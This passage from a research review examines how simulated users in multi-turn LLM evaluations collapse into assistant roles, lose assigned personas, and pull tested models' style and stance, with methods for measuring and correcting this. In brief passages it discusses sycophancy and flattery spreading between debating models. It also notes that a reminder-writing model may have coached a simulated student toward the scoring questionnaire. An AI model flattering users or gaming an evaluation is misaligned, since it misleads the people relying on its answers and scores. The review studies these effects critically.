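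UserLM-8b was much better than GPT-4o at ending conversations at the right point. It scored 63.5 out of 100 on a combined measure of whether a simulator stops when the real user stopped, and only then. GPT-4o scored 1.4 because it hardly ever stopped.

Results from Naous and colleagues show that a stronger assistant isn't reliably a better simulator. They also report that better assistants make worse simulators, but their evidence doesn't support that as a general claim. They compared a small Llama assistant with a large one, and GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o. In both pairs, the larger model did better on three of the six tests and worse on the other three, sometimes by tiny margins. Both larger models were worse at staying in the user's role, which is a serious fault in a simulated user.

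They then used the simulators to test GPT-4o on 65 mathematics and programming problems, with ten conversations for each problem. GPT-4o solved 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but their results for mathematics and programming make this less certain.

| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
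| Information revealed when GPT-4o plays the user | 97.1% | 79.1% |
| Information revealed when UserLM-8b plays the user | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| Success rate with GPT-4o as the user | 85% | 70% |
| Success rate with UserLM-8b as the user | 46% | 63% |

UserLM-8b left out nearly a quarter of the information in the mathematics problems, all of which was needed to solve them. In programming, the two simulators revealed similar amounts of information, and the success rate fell by only seven points. The overall scores imply that about 20 of the 65 problems were mathematical, so these would account for roughly 70% of the total fall. Real users also forget to mention things, but they usually notice when the answer makes no sense.

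Naous and colleagues also stopped UserLM-8b from ending conversations, repeating itself word for word and beginning messages with "I", "You" or "Here". They discarded messages of more than 25 words, because longer ones tended to reveal the whole problem. The 57.4% therefore describes GPT-4o with a user whose messages were kept short. In 44% of conversations, UserLM-8b added demands that weren't part of the task, for example that a function be called "rabbit". GPT-4o did this in about 1% of conversations when it played the user.

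### Choosing a simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, compared simulators by how useful they were as training partners. They trained four copies of a small assistant, each with a different simulated user, and kept the rest of the training the same. Three of the users were the same model with role-play prompts: one followed a basic prompt, one began with a real person's opening message, and one had a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. For the fourth, they trained the model on user messages from WildChat, much as Naous and colleagues had done.

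In a study with 283 people, each participant worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply in at least five rounds. Participants preferred the assistant that had practised with the basic role-playing user to the untrained one in only 50.6% of comparisons, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant that had practised with the trained user to the untrained assistant in 58.1% of comparisons, and to the one that had practised with the role-playing user in 57.3%. These gains are moderate, but they are based on real people's choices, whereas most measures of simulator quality compare text with text.

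Real opening messages and personas helped somewhat. On a benchmark built from real conversations, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing user beat the untrained assistant 55.4% of the time. Adding personas raised this to 61.3%, while using the trained user instead raised it to 68.4%. A larger trained user helped, but a larger and newer role-playing model brought no significant gain. This suggests that switching to the latest assistant may not improve a simulated user, although the largest role-playing model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about today's strongest systems.

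Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants with different simulated users, which bears more directly on drift. With the basic role-playing user, the assistant trained with that user scored 88.5 out of 100, and the one trained with the trained user scored 88.7. With the trained user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. The gap remained with another trained user, built from different conversations, that neither assistant had met, so it was not merely due to the second assistant's familiarity with its training partner. The role-playing user was too easy to reveal this difference. A simulated user who is too cooperative could likewise hide differences in how well models keep their character, though nobody has yet run this comparison with a measure of persona.

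Some researchers make the simulated user deliberately difficult. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, study whether chatbots support or harm the people who use them. Their simulated users have a persona and an ordinary goal, but also a hidden goal of getting the tested model to fail. They must do something specific at certain turns and respond freely in between. In one example, a learner wants the model to choose between a design course and a programming course, and in turn three starts to stress that the enrolment deadline is close. Every tested model therefore faces the same pressure at the same stage, though the wording varies.

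To check the simulator, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had internal experts rate how realistic the simulated users were and how much pressure they put on the tested model. Rating these separately makes sense because they can conflict, since most people who ask for advice about a course don't repeatedly press for a direct answer. Researchers need enough pressure to test whether a model can lose its character, but to estimate how often this happens, they need simulated users who push no harder than real ones.

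The trained user models have a further weakness in very long dialogues, because most of the users they learned from had left long before round 60. Naous and colleagues trained theirs on at most 2,048 tokens at a time, or perhaps 1,500 words, and Suh and colleagues capped conversations at five rounds, which covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat. Researchers can block the marker that ends the conversation, as Naous and colleagues did, but the model then has to play a user who stays, and its training data contain very few of them.

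## When the simulated user stops acting like a user

A model with a prompt to play the user will stay in a conversation for as long as the program runs, but it may not remain a user. Such role collapse is easy to confuse with milder failures that affect a test differently. Marta, the invented beekeeper from the previous section, could go wrong in four ways:

- She answers like an assistant. The tested model asks about the hive, and Marta writes "Here are three signs that a colony has swarmed."
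- She echoes her partner. The tested model wishes her luck with the new queen, and Marta wishes it luck with *its* new queen.
- She loses her assigned traits. She still asks about her bees, but in long, courteous paragraphs, and she no longer seems to teach at a school.
- She agrees too soon. The tested model blames a cold night, and Marta replies DONE without mentioning the peanut-shaped cells.

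Answering like an assistant and echoing are forms of role collapse. In the other two cases, Marta still acts like a user, but not like the one the researchers described.

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) ran into such failures early, while building *TOOLSANDBOX*, a test for agents that handle messages, reminders and phone settings. GPT-4o played the user. In one of their examples, GPT-4o "became an assistant instead". In another, the user only wanted to postpone a reminder, but GPT-4o invented a doctor's appointment when the agent asked for details.

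Human annotators read 1,032 dialogues for each version of the prompt. When the prompt contained only the user's goal, the simulator broke its instructions in 64 dialogues (6.2%). Adding a statement of what the user knows and some example dialogues reduced this to eight. The rate of invented facts fell less sharply, from 12.4% to 7.0%. Because the simulator had trouble with role reversal, the final prompt calls the agent "User B", as if it were another user. The same prompt tells the simulated user to stop once the agent has finished, even if the user can't check the result, which makes early agreement more likely.

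### Customers who start selling

*Echoing*, by Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce (2025), reports much higher rates. It studies agents that do business with each other on behalf of people or companies. This differs from simulating users for a test, but the customer's side is very similar, because a model has to keep acting as a customer while another model serves it.

In three of the four domains, a customer and a seller negotiated over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. In the fourth, a patient consulted a doctor. The team paired each of 22 customer set-ups, which varied in model and level of reasoning, with each of three sellers, giving 66 configurations and over 2,500 conversations. Each agent had private goals and tools and saw only the other's messages. A conversation ended when the agents reached a deal or had each taken 12 turns.

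OpenAI's o3, playing a customer, was supposed to buy supplies. When the seller couldn't find lithium-ion cells in its catalogue, o3 wrote "Great news—we can meet your requirements" and offered to sell the seller 100,000 cells at $3.20 each. Another simulated customer replied to a hotel's confirmation with "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

Shekkizhar and colleagues used GPT-4o to check each completed conversation for echoing, given a description of both roles. It identified whether an agent had taken over the other's role, which agent it was and where this began. Its labels matched those of human reviewers in 91.1% of a sample of 150 conversations, about half of which it had flagged. Other judge models gave different totals. On a common sample, GPT-4o flagged 28.0% of conversations and GPT-4.1 flagged 46.2%, so Shekkizhar and colleagues infer that their own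 rates may be too low. But based on the human labels, GPT-4o's false alarms and misses would roughly cancel out, leaving the true rate for the common sample close to 28%.

Echoing rates reached about 70% but varied widely by model and domain. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73% of conversations in each of the three sales domains, and GPT-5 in 2 to 10%. GPT-4o ranged from 17% when buying supplies to 58% when buying a car. Reasoning before replying helped little, with echoing in 32.8% of conversations compared with 37.7% for models that didn't reason, and more reasoning made no difference. Echoing was less common in medical consultations. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

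Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and conversations with echoing averaged only 9.6 turns. Many of the slips therefore came near the end, when the two sides were confirming a deal and saying goodbye. Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute echoing to the length of the conversation, but these models may simply tend to write lines like "Is there anything else I can assist you with today?" at that stage. An experiment could separate the two explanations by postponing the deal until turn 20 in some conversations and closing it by turn 3 in others.

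The prompt may also have contributed. It began "You are a customer agent", which is easy to misread as customer service, and instructed the model to be friendly and increase the value of the booking. A more explicit version specified that the customer was booking for itself and had no responsibility for the hotel's success. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed at much the same rate with either version, so ambiguity can't fully explain the echoing.

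### Why simulated users slip

Researchers mainly blame the model's training as an assistant, the fading influence of its instructions and the growing amount of text from its partner.

The case for training starts with an asymmetry in *Echoing*: customers slipped more often than sellers, whose job resembles an assistant's. However, the team had picked three sellers that seldom echoed, so the comparison isn't quite fair. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* offers more direct evidence from inside a model. The researchers gave Qwen 3.5 9B 720 real dialogues and had it reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They then computed the average difference in its internal activity:

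$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\big(h(d,\text{user}) - h(d,\text{assistant})\big).$$

Here $D$ is the set of dialogues and $h$ is the activity as the model writes the first token of its reflection. Because both reflections concern the same dialogue, the subtraction removes most of the effect of the topic. The resulting direction, the "user role vector", points away from most assistant-like traits, especially being accommodating, rational and cooperative, though the overlaps are modest.

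When the researchers pushed the model along this direction, its requests became shorter and more casual. Their rating for how user-like they were rose from 1.51 to 3.76 on a five-point scale at the most effective layer of the network. But the push produces a generic user, and a strong push exaggerates how users behave. In a tutoring test, real students expressed doubt in 33.7% of their messages, while the simulated student did so in 57.2% under the strongest push. Strong pushes also made the simulator less faithful to descriptions of individual people.

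Neither GPT-5.4 nor Gemini 3 Flash was good at predicting when users leave. The researchers showed them 735 real conversations that ended after eight rounds and asked at every round whether the user would now give up. GPT-5.4 identified the right round in 3.9% of conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 10.7%. A simulator this inaccurate could easily end some dialogues too early and others far too late.

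The same study offers evidence about fading instructions. Qwen wrote the user's side of 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, while the assistant's messages stayed as recorded. Qwen's activity along the user direction declined as the conversations went on, with all four prompts. The recorded assistant couldn't respond to Qwen's slips, so a feedback loop between the two sides can't explain the decline. But as the assistant's text accumulated, the instruction was also further back in the conversation, and the experiment doesn't separate these possible causes. Activity along the direction is also only moderately correlated with realistic behaviour ($r = 0.43$, or $0.31$ after allowing for message length). It would also help to know whether real users' later messages show the same decline.

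The most telling experiment on the partner's text is in *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), which changed only how the simulator saw the conversation. A "client" with a persona talked to a "responder" for up to 20 messages. In one condition, the client received a shared transcript with fixed role labels. In the other, the program stored who had said what and relabelled the history for each speaker, marking the speaker's own lines SELF and the other's PARTNER. Luo and Laban call this method *egocentric context projection*.

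One client that saw the shared transcript needed help with its finances, but soon asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Human annotators looked for messages that fitted the other speaker's role better than the writer's own. The table gives the proportion of dialogues with at least one such message when the client saw the shared transcript.

| Client | Responder: GPT-4o mini | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
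|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With relabelled histories, the annotators found no echoing in any of the nine pairings, which shows how much echoing wrong labels can cause. However, the shared transcript is close to a mistake that careful researchers already avoid by swapping the user and assistant labels, as described in the previous section. Correct labels also don't always prevent echoing, because each agent in *Echoing* already had its own history, with its own messages labelled as the assistant's, and many agents still echoed.

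The sample may also be effectively smaller than its 150 conversations. Luo and Laban ran three for each of 50 personas, but they set the models to always choose the most likely next word, so the three may hardly differ. The responder's prompt forbade structured advice and supportive talk, which an ordinary assistant would offer.

Relabelling did much less to preserve the client's traits. Luo and Laban asked the client about its values, motives and ways of coping with stress, then measured how far its answers had moved from those it gave before the conversation. On a scale where 0 means the answers match in meaning and 1 means they are unrelated, relabelling reduced the movement by only 0.006 to 0.042. A simulator can evidently stay in its own role and still drift from its original traits.

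### Reminding the simulator who it is

One simple remedy is to make the model state its role each time it writes. Shekkizhar and colleagues required every reply to contain one field for the role and one for the message, and passed only the message to the other agent. Echoing fell to about 9%. This figure isn't comparable with the 70% because it covers only the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the worst rates, were left out because they couldn't combine the format with their tools.

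Another attempt backfired. Every few turns, the program added the agent's role instruction to the agent's own latest message in the history. One customer, already talking like hotel staff, began to imitate the instruction's format and ended a message to the hotel with a heading about reasserting its identity and the line "You are a customer agent."

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* tests reminders more thoroughly, in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with high or moderate ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day. DeepSeek V4 Flash played the friend, and each side wrote 14 messages. After every four messages, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

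Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The model still played a student, but most of the symptoms had disappeared. The researchers compared three kinds of reminder: a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona, the full persona text, and a new instruction, written by another model, about whichever behaviours had faded or become exaggerated. Reminders came either at fixed points (after messages 8, 16 and 24) or whenever the rating differed from the first check by more than about four points.

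| Reminder | Timing | Reduction in rate of decline | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 7.6 |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 22% | 10.9 |
| Two sentences | When the rating moved | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full persona | Fixed | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full persona | When the rating moved | 38% | 12.9 |
| Specific behaviours | When the rating moved | 87% | 18.9 |

Waiting for the rating to move before sending a reminder brought no clear overall benefit. The median conversation received four or five general reminders this way, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, which had no significant effect when symptoms were moderate.

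The 87% warrants more caution. The model that wrote the specific instructions saw the same 18 questions that the judges used for scoring, so it may have coached the student to do well on that questionnaire. The researchers also didn't try specific instructions at fixed times. And since the study included no real students, some of the decline may be normal. A person with ADHD who has told a friend about the lost homework and the missed bus may spend the next four messages on something else.

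The percentages apply only to the decline after message 8. By then, the students without reminders had already lost roughly 8 of the 20 points they would lose in total, so a first reminder after message 4 might be worth testing. Each reminder was visible to the student for only one reply, which may be why these simulators didn't start writing reminders of their own.

### What collapse does to a drift curve

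If a simulated user starts acting like a second assistant in round 10 of a 20-round dialogue, the tested model's score might jump suddenly at that point. Averaging scores across dialogues hides the jump, because the switch happens at a different round each time.

Let $c_t$ be the share of partners that have collapsed by round $t$, $U_t$ the tested model's average score where the partner is still a user, and $V_t$ its average score where the partner has collapsed. The published curve is then

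$$D_{\text{obs}}(t) = (1-c_t)\,U_t + c_t\,V_t.$$

A model might always score 0.9 when its partner acts like a user and 0.5 when its partner acts like another assistant. If no simulated user has started acting like an assistant by round 10, and the share that have then rises steadily to half by round 20, the model's average score falls from 0.9 to 0.7. This looks like gradual drift, although the model hasn't changed in its conversations with partners that still act like users.

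Collapse can also hide drift. In the Assistant Axis experiment, emotional messages from a therapy client moved models away from their usual character. A simulated client who starts giving advice stops sending those messages, and the tested model may return to normal. If the model's score falls to 0.5 with the client and recovers to 0.9 after a collapse, and half the dialogues collapse as before, the average score is 0.7 when it should be 0.5.

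The tested model may take over the user's role after the simulated user abandons it. In Luo and Laban's financial example, the client eventually told the responder "I'm here for you", and the responder thanked it and said how good it was to have someone to chat with. If the responder had been an assistant under test, a judge reading only its side would have recorded a clear case of persona drift.

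### Checks on the partner

A drift study should therefore score the partner's messages as well as the tested model's, and publish the results by round. For each partner message, a judge can assess whether any user would write it and whether the particular user being simulated would. The judge can also check whether the message breaks the simulator's own rules. For example, *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether models keep to an assigned role, forbids its simulated users to write the assistant's lines or summarise the conversation back to it.

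The simulated user also needs a separate score for each tested model. In a check that Lu, Holleis and colleagues published in 2024, the simulated user made errors in about 8% of dialogues whether the agent was GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro, so these errors are unlikely to explain the differences between the agents' scores. Other researchers can't assume their error rates will be this similar across agents, because with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the client in *SPASM*, echoing ranged from 12 to 41% depending on the responder.

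People should check a judge model on the kind of dialogue it will screen. After the relabelling in *SPASM*, the judge still flagged 3 to 24% of dialogues for echoing, although the human annotators found none. Researchers who relied on this judge could discard almost a quarter of their good dialogues.

Discarding dialogues in which the simulated partner collapses can bias the results even with a perfect judge, because the tested model can help cause the collapse. Suppose that the tested model loses its character in 40 of 100 dialogues and scores 0.4 in each, and that half of the partners in those dialogues become confused and collapse as a result. In the other 60 dialogues it scores 0.9, and only six partners collapse. The average across all 100 dialogues is 0.70. If the researchers drop the 26 dialogues with a collapsed partner, the average rises to 0.76, so the model looks steadier than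 it was. If partners instead collapse more often when the tested model behaves like an ideal assistant, discarding those dialogues makes it look less steady than it was.

Researchers should choose the rule for discarding material before they see the tested model's scores. For example, they could end each dialogue at the first partner message that two judges consider assistant-like. They should then report how many dialogues remain at each round and show the curve with and without the discarded material. If scores run from 0 to 1, they can also easily add a worst-case range. In the example, the discarded 26% could have averaged anything from 0 to 1, so the overall average must lie between 0.57 and 0.83. If two tested models have overlapping ranges, the remaining dialogues aren't enough to tell which model is steadier.

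Gholami and colleagues rewrite a faulty message before sending it, which loses fewer dialogues. Researchers who do this should still publish the number of rewrites per round, because a partner that needs every message corrected by round 40 is no longer simulating a user well.

For long tests, the collapse rate per round matters more than the rate per dialogue. If 1% of the remaining partners collapse in each round, about 10% will have collapsed after 10 rounds and 45% after 60. The experiments described here covered at most about 20 rounds, and their collapse rates may not stay constant beyond that.

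## How the partner changes the model being tested

A simulated user that always stays in its role can still change the model it talks to. People also adjust to their conversation partners, for example by slowing down for a foreigner, picking up a friend's accent or answering short messages with short ones. Howard Giles and other researchers of human speech call this *accommodation*. It includes convergence, in which people come to speak more alike, and divergence, in which they emphasise their differences. In drift studies, researchers mostly see convergence, in which the tested model takes on some of its partner's style, stance or persona.

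### Accommodation, length and sycophancy

Suppose a museum instructs its chatbot to be formal, but by round 15 the chatbot is trading jokes with a visitor. It may have accommodated to the visitor's joking, or its instructions may have lost influence as the conversation grew, so that it fell back on a chatty default manner. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites several studies of this loss of influence in longer conversations, including one in which models eventually returned to their default way of answering. Testing the chatbot with a solemn visitor would help distinguish the two explanations. The chatbot will start joking anyway if its instructions are fading, but will stay formal or become even more so if it is accommodating to the visitor.

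*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with people whether or not they are right. A chatbot is being sycophantic if it gives in when the visitor insists that Vermeer painted a Rembrandt, even if every sentence it writes is formal. Sycophancy overlaps with accommodation when a model adopts its partner's opinions, but style and opinion can also change independently. In the debates that Ko and Geiping ran, Grok 4.1's messages for and against a proposal became more alike while the opinions behind them remained different.

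A model's accommodation to its partner distorts its drift score even when the partner plays its role perfectly. In *Chameleon LLMs*, Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025) had GPT-4o mini play users with exaggerated personalities, such as "Chronically Cynical", in scenes like a complaint or a car purchase. These users talked to seven chat models that had no instructions about their own personality. Each model had 1,000 conversations and filled in a 50-item personality questionnaire before each one and after ten rounds.

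The more agreeable the simulated user, the more the chatbot's agreeableness rose (an average correlation of 0.38). Conscientiousness followed the same pattern (0.34). The users mostly played their assigned personalities recognisably, and a judge model reading the transcript picked the correct personality from four descriptions 90.6% of the time. The chatbots' scores therefore depended on the personality assigned to the user, and a study with cheerful users would have found a different "drift" from a study with cynical ones.

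The partner can also change the model's behavior without the model imitating it. Chatbots became more agreeable when the user was less emotionally stable (a correlation of −0.30). A researcher who only checks whether the model has started to resemble its partner would miss this effect.

In a longer, 30-round test with Mistral Small 3, most of the change came within the first five rounds, though conscientiousness took up to ten. That would make an eight-round test like the one by Li and colleagues especially vulnerable. But Xing and colleagues averaged over users of all kinds, and if a chatbot simply mirrored them, its rises and falls would partly cancel out, so some of the early change probably comes from being in a service conversation, whoever the customer is.

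Telling the model not to adapt to its partner doesn't seem to work. When Xing and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini not to imitate the user or change its personality, its adaptation did not fall significantly.

### Measuring the pull between two models

To measure the partner's effect, Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 subjects, from school uniforms to the death penalty. A turn here apparently includes a message from each side, since they also compare what the two models wrote in the same turn. One model received arguments in favour and the other arguments against. Their instructions were otherwise the same, and the opening message was neutral.

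The baseline for 17 mixed pairings of seven models was self-chats on the same subjects. Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5 were paired twice, so there were 16 different pairs.

They converted each message into an embedding of 384 numbers, so that messages with similar meanings lie close together. They then subtracted the average embedding for each subject, because otherwise debates about zoos and taxes would lie far apart regardless of the models' styles. The main measures use only each model's last message, called its *endpoint*.

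Take one subject and two models, A and B. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be their endpoints in self-chat, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ their endpoints when they debate each other. The *partnerward pull* on A is

$$\alpha_A = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}.$$

This is how far A has moved along the line from its own self-chat endpoint to B's. A value of 0 means no movement in that direction, and 1 means that A has gone all the way. *Dominance* compares the two pulls:

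$$\Delta_{A\succ B} = \alpha_B - \alpha_A.$$

It is positive when B moves further towards A than A moves towards B. *Pair contraction* measures how much closer together the models end up:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\lVert m_A - m_B\rVert}{\lVert s_A - s_B\rVert}.$$

Finally, *off-axis drift* is the part of A's movement that leads neither towards B nor away from it:

$$\delta_A^{\perp} = \frac{\lVert (m_A - s_A) - \alpha_A(s_B - s_A)\rVert}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert}.$$

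Suppose model A ends at 0 in self-chat and model B ends at 10, on a scale from 0 (very terse) to 10 (very flowery). When they talk to each other, A ends at 4 and B at 8. A has moved four tenths of the way to B, so its pull is 0.4, and B's is 0.2 by the same calculation. B therefore dominates A by 0.2, the difference between the two pulls. The gap between them has shrunk from 10 to 4, a contraction of 60%. Off-axis drift is zero because the scale has only one dimension.

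Two models can each move towards the other's usual style and still finish further apart, because embeddings have many dimensions and the models can also move at right angles to the line between those styles. If each model moves 8 units at right angles, its off-axis drift is 0.8. When both move in the same direction, they are still 4 units apart. When they move in opposite directions, they end about 16.5 units apart and the contraction is −65%, although neither pull has changed.

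### What the debates showed

| Model | Partnerward pull | Off-axis drift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.788 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.588 | 0.871 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.869 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.888 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.773 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.773 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.734 |

The gap between paired models contracted by 23.6% on average. The contraction ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok with Gemini Flash, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the models had moved only along a single line, pulls of this size would have closed about 90% of the gap, so sideways movement has a large effect.

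Most of that off-axis drift has little to do with the partner. Ko and Geiping replaced each mixed endpoint with the same model's self-chat endpoint on a different subject, and the drift still averaged 0.752, compared with 0.817 in the real debates. Only the difference of 0.065 is evidence that the interaction between the two models produced something new.

Claude Haiku had the most influence on Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash, which each moved towards Haiku by about 0.5 more than Haiku moved towards them. Its margin over Qwen was only 0.04, with an interval that includes zero, although Ko and Geiping describe Haiku as dominating all its partners.

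A judge model also scored the style of each message. In self-chat, Haiku spent about a third of its argument commenting on the conversation itself, roughly three times as much as any other highlighted model. Its partners did this more with Haiku than with copies of themselves, by an average of 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku kept asking Gemini Flash Lite whether the two had settled anything or were just reinforcing their agreement. Gemini Flash Lite eventually agreed that its own replies had led them into "increasingly elevated and aspirational territory."

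Flattery also spread between models, most strongly from Gemini Flash Lite (0.12), Qwen (0.10) and GPT-4o mini (0.08). When Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini debated school uniforms, they gradually stopped arguing and thanked each other for their dedication. A drift study that used one of these models as the partner could report that every model it tested becomes flattering over time, when the partner had contributed to the change.

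Part of this transfer may occur simply because the model is responding to what its partner said. If the partner asks whether the debate is going in circles, the model can hardly answer without discussing the debate. Agreement also rose in these conversations generally, from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the late ones, so the comparison with self-chat is important for showing which models praise more with a particular partner than they would have anyway.

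### Problems with the pull and contraction figures

Ko and Geiping checked how much off-axis drift would appear without a partner's influence. The partner's apparent pull on the model being tested needs the same check, because chance can produce it.

Imagine that A usually ends at the point (0, 0) and B at (10, 0), and that neither affects the other. In one self-chat, A happens to end at (0, 5). In the mixed debate, it ends at (0, 0) as usual. A has only returned to its normal position, but the formula gives

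$$\alpha_A = \frac{(0,-5)\cdot(10,-5)}{10^2+5^2} = \frac{25}{125} = 0.2.$$

A stray endpoint at (0, −5) would also give 0.2, so averaging over many debates doesn't remove the error. In hundreds of dimensions, nearly all random variation is sideways in this sense. If A's self-chat endpoint varies between runs with total variance $\sigma_A^2$, the false pull is roughly $\sigma_A^2/\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2$.

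The published figures for the spread of each model's endpoints give a rough upper limit on the false pull that chance could produce. If all of that spread were chance, Haiku would show a false pull of about 0.43 towards Gemini Flash, and Gemini Flash would show only about 0.10 towards Haiku. In the real debates, Gemini Flash moved 0.48 further towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards it. The result is more convincing because chance would have produced a difference in the opposite direction.

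The evidence that GPT-4.1 nano is easily influenced is weaker. It moved 0.36 further towards GPT-4o mini than GPT-4o mini moved towards it, which is barely more than the difference of up to about 0.35 that chance could produce. Its figure of 0.665 also comes from a single pair, because it had no other partner in the experiment. Several self-chats on each subject would show how much of the spread is due to chance.

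Contraction has a different problem, because the two mixed endpoints come from the same debate while the self-chat endpoints come from two separate debates. Two models that have just spent several turns discussing the cost of rural school buses will both mention buses, whatever their styles, and subtracting the average for the topic "free college" won't remove that similarity. To avoid this, one could run each debate twice and compare A's last message in one run with B's last message in the other.

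The averaging method also affects the results. When Ko and Geiping averaged each model's endpoints over all subjects before comparing them, contraction rose from 23.6% to 44.0%, and the dominant model changed in 7 of the 17 pairings. They sensibly base their conclusions on comparisons within each subject. A second embedding model gave broadly similar contractions.

These debates were also between mostly small, inexpensive models, each given an opinion to defend. A user who wants help with a spreadsheet influences a model differently, and the figures can't be used to predict how strongly.

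### Separating the partner from the length

A researcher who wants to know why the museum chatbot became less formal can compare its answers to the same question after four kinds of history. These scores are invented:

| What comes before the question | Formality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| Neutral text as long as the conversations below | 0.85 |
| 20 rounds with a partner who has no persona | 0.75 |
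| 20 rounds with a partner who jokes | 0.55 |

By subtraction, length accounts for 0.05 of the fall, ordinary conversation for 0.10 and the joking persona for 0.20. Without the middle two rows, a reader might mistake the whole 0.35 fall for a failure to remember instructions.

The neutral text serves the same purpose as the filler that Ding and colleagues used in *ContextEcho*. It shows the effect of a longer context, provided that the text has no effect of its own. That is hard to guarantee. Meaningless text is unusual and may itself change the model's behavior, while sensible text has a subject and a style that may also influence it. Filler that contains assistant replies is especially problematic because the model treats them as its own and may copy their tone. Comparing results from two or three quite different fillers would show how much the choice of filler affects them.

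Testers can separate the effect of assigned traits from the effect of talking to someone by using a partner without a persona, like the one with an empty system prompt in the LLaMA2 experiment. The 0.10 in the example still combines the effects of that partner's default manner, the subject, and the exchange itself.

The joking partner may also become sillier as the chatbot starts to joke back. To see how much this feedback contributes, researchers can compare this partner with one that doesn't drift. To keep a partner steady, they might score each of its messages for humour and replace any that fall outside a fixed range. Or they could show it only its instructions and the chatbot's latest reply, so that the longer history can't influence it, though it would then forget what it had already said. If the chatbot changes just as much with a steady partner, feedback wasn't the cause. The chatbot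 may still have accommodated its partner, since a partner that makes the same sort of joke 20 times can influence a model without changing itself.

*Crossing* tests every model with every partner. Let $y_{mp}$ be the fall in the score of model $m$ with partner $p$. Then

$$y_{mp} = \mu + a_m + b_p + c_{mp} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the average fall, $a_m$ belongs to the tested model, $b_p$ to the partner and $c_{mp}$ to that particular combination. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is chance. If model X falls by 0.1 with a calm partner and 0.3 with an anxious one, and model Y by 0.2 and 0.4, the anxious partner adds 0.2 to both and X is steadier either way. If Y instead falls by 0.4 and 0.2, neither model is steadier in general. Researchers need several dialogues for each combination, or they can't distinguish $c_{mp}$ from chance.

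Lu and colleagues used a crossed design in the Assistant Axis experiment. This design can't remove the effect of dialogue length, which is present in every combination, or the effect of habits that all the partners share.

A simpler approach is to give every tested model the same partner messages. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) took dialogues from radio interviews, film scripts and a collection for English learners, and had 16 models take over one speaker's lines. They compared each reply with the original line and with a random line from the same collection. In 79% of the 48 combinations of model and collection, the model reused significantly more words from the previous message than the original speaker had. Models trained to follow instructions generally adapted less to their partner's language than models without that training.

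When every model receives the same messages, different partners can't explain why one model changes more than another. To separate the partner's effect on a model from the effect of the dialogue's length, researchers also need a second script or neutral filler.

Subtraction, as in the museum example, works only if the causes' effects add together, and they may not. A joking partner might influence a model more easily after 50 rounds, when the model follows its instructions less closely, than in round 5. Comparing the four histories at several lengths would reveal this, because the gap between the results with the joking partner and those with the partner without a persona would widen over time.

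### People pull models too

One could object that nothing needs correcting, because real users also have moods, opinions and ways of writing, and a model that follows them is showing real behaviour. Conversations with people support this objection.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied WildChat conversations in eight languages, each with two to ten rounds. For a given feature, such as the use of negations, the score is

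$$P(\text{reply has it} \mid \text{previous message has it}) - P(\text{reply has it}).$$

In English, ChatGPT was 21 percentage points more likely than usual to write negations such as "not" when the user had just written one, a score of 0.213. Across nine kinds of function word, such as pronouns and articles, it averaged 0.068, while its users averaged 0.035 in response to ChatGPT. People talking to other people scored between 0.02 and 0.04, so users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other, and ChatGPT adapted about twice as much.

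The gap was larger for common nouns, at 0.442 for ChatGPT and 0.141 for its users. Answers tend to repeat words from the question, which may explain some of the gap. But in a collection of human technical support chats, the people giving help scored no higher than those asking for it. Function words are still better evidence about style because they depend less on the topic.

These scores showed no consistent trend over the rounds, so ChatGPT adapted to the latest message about as readily early in a conversation as later. This kind of matching alone would therefore hardly explain a steady decline over 50 rounds, unless the user's style was also changing. However, the conversations were short and came only from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

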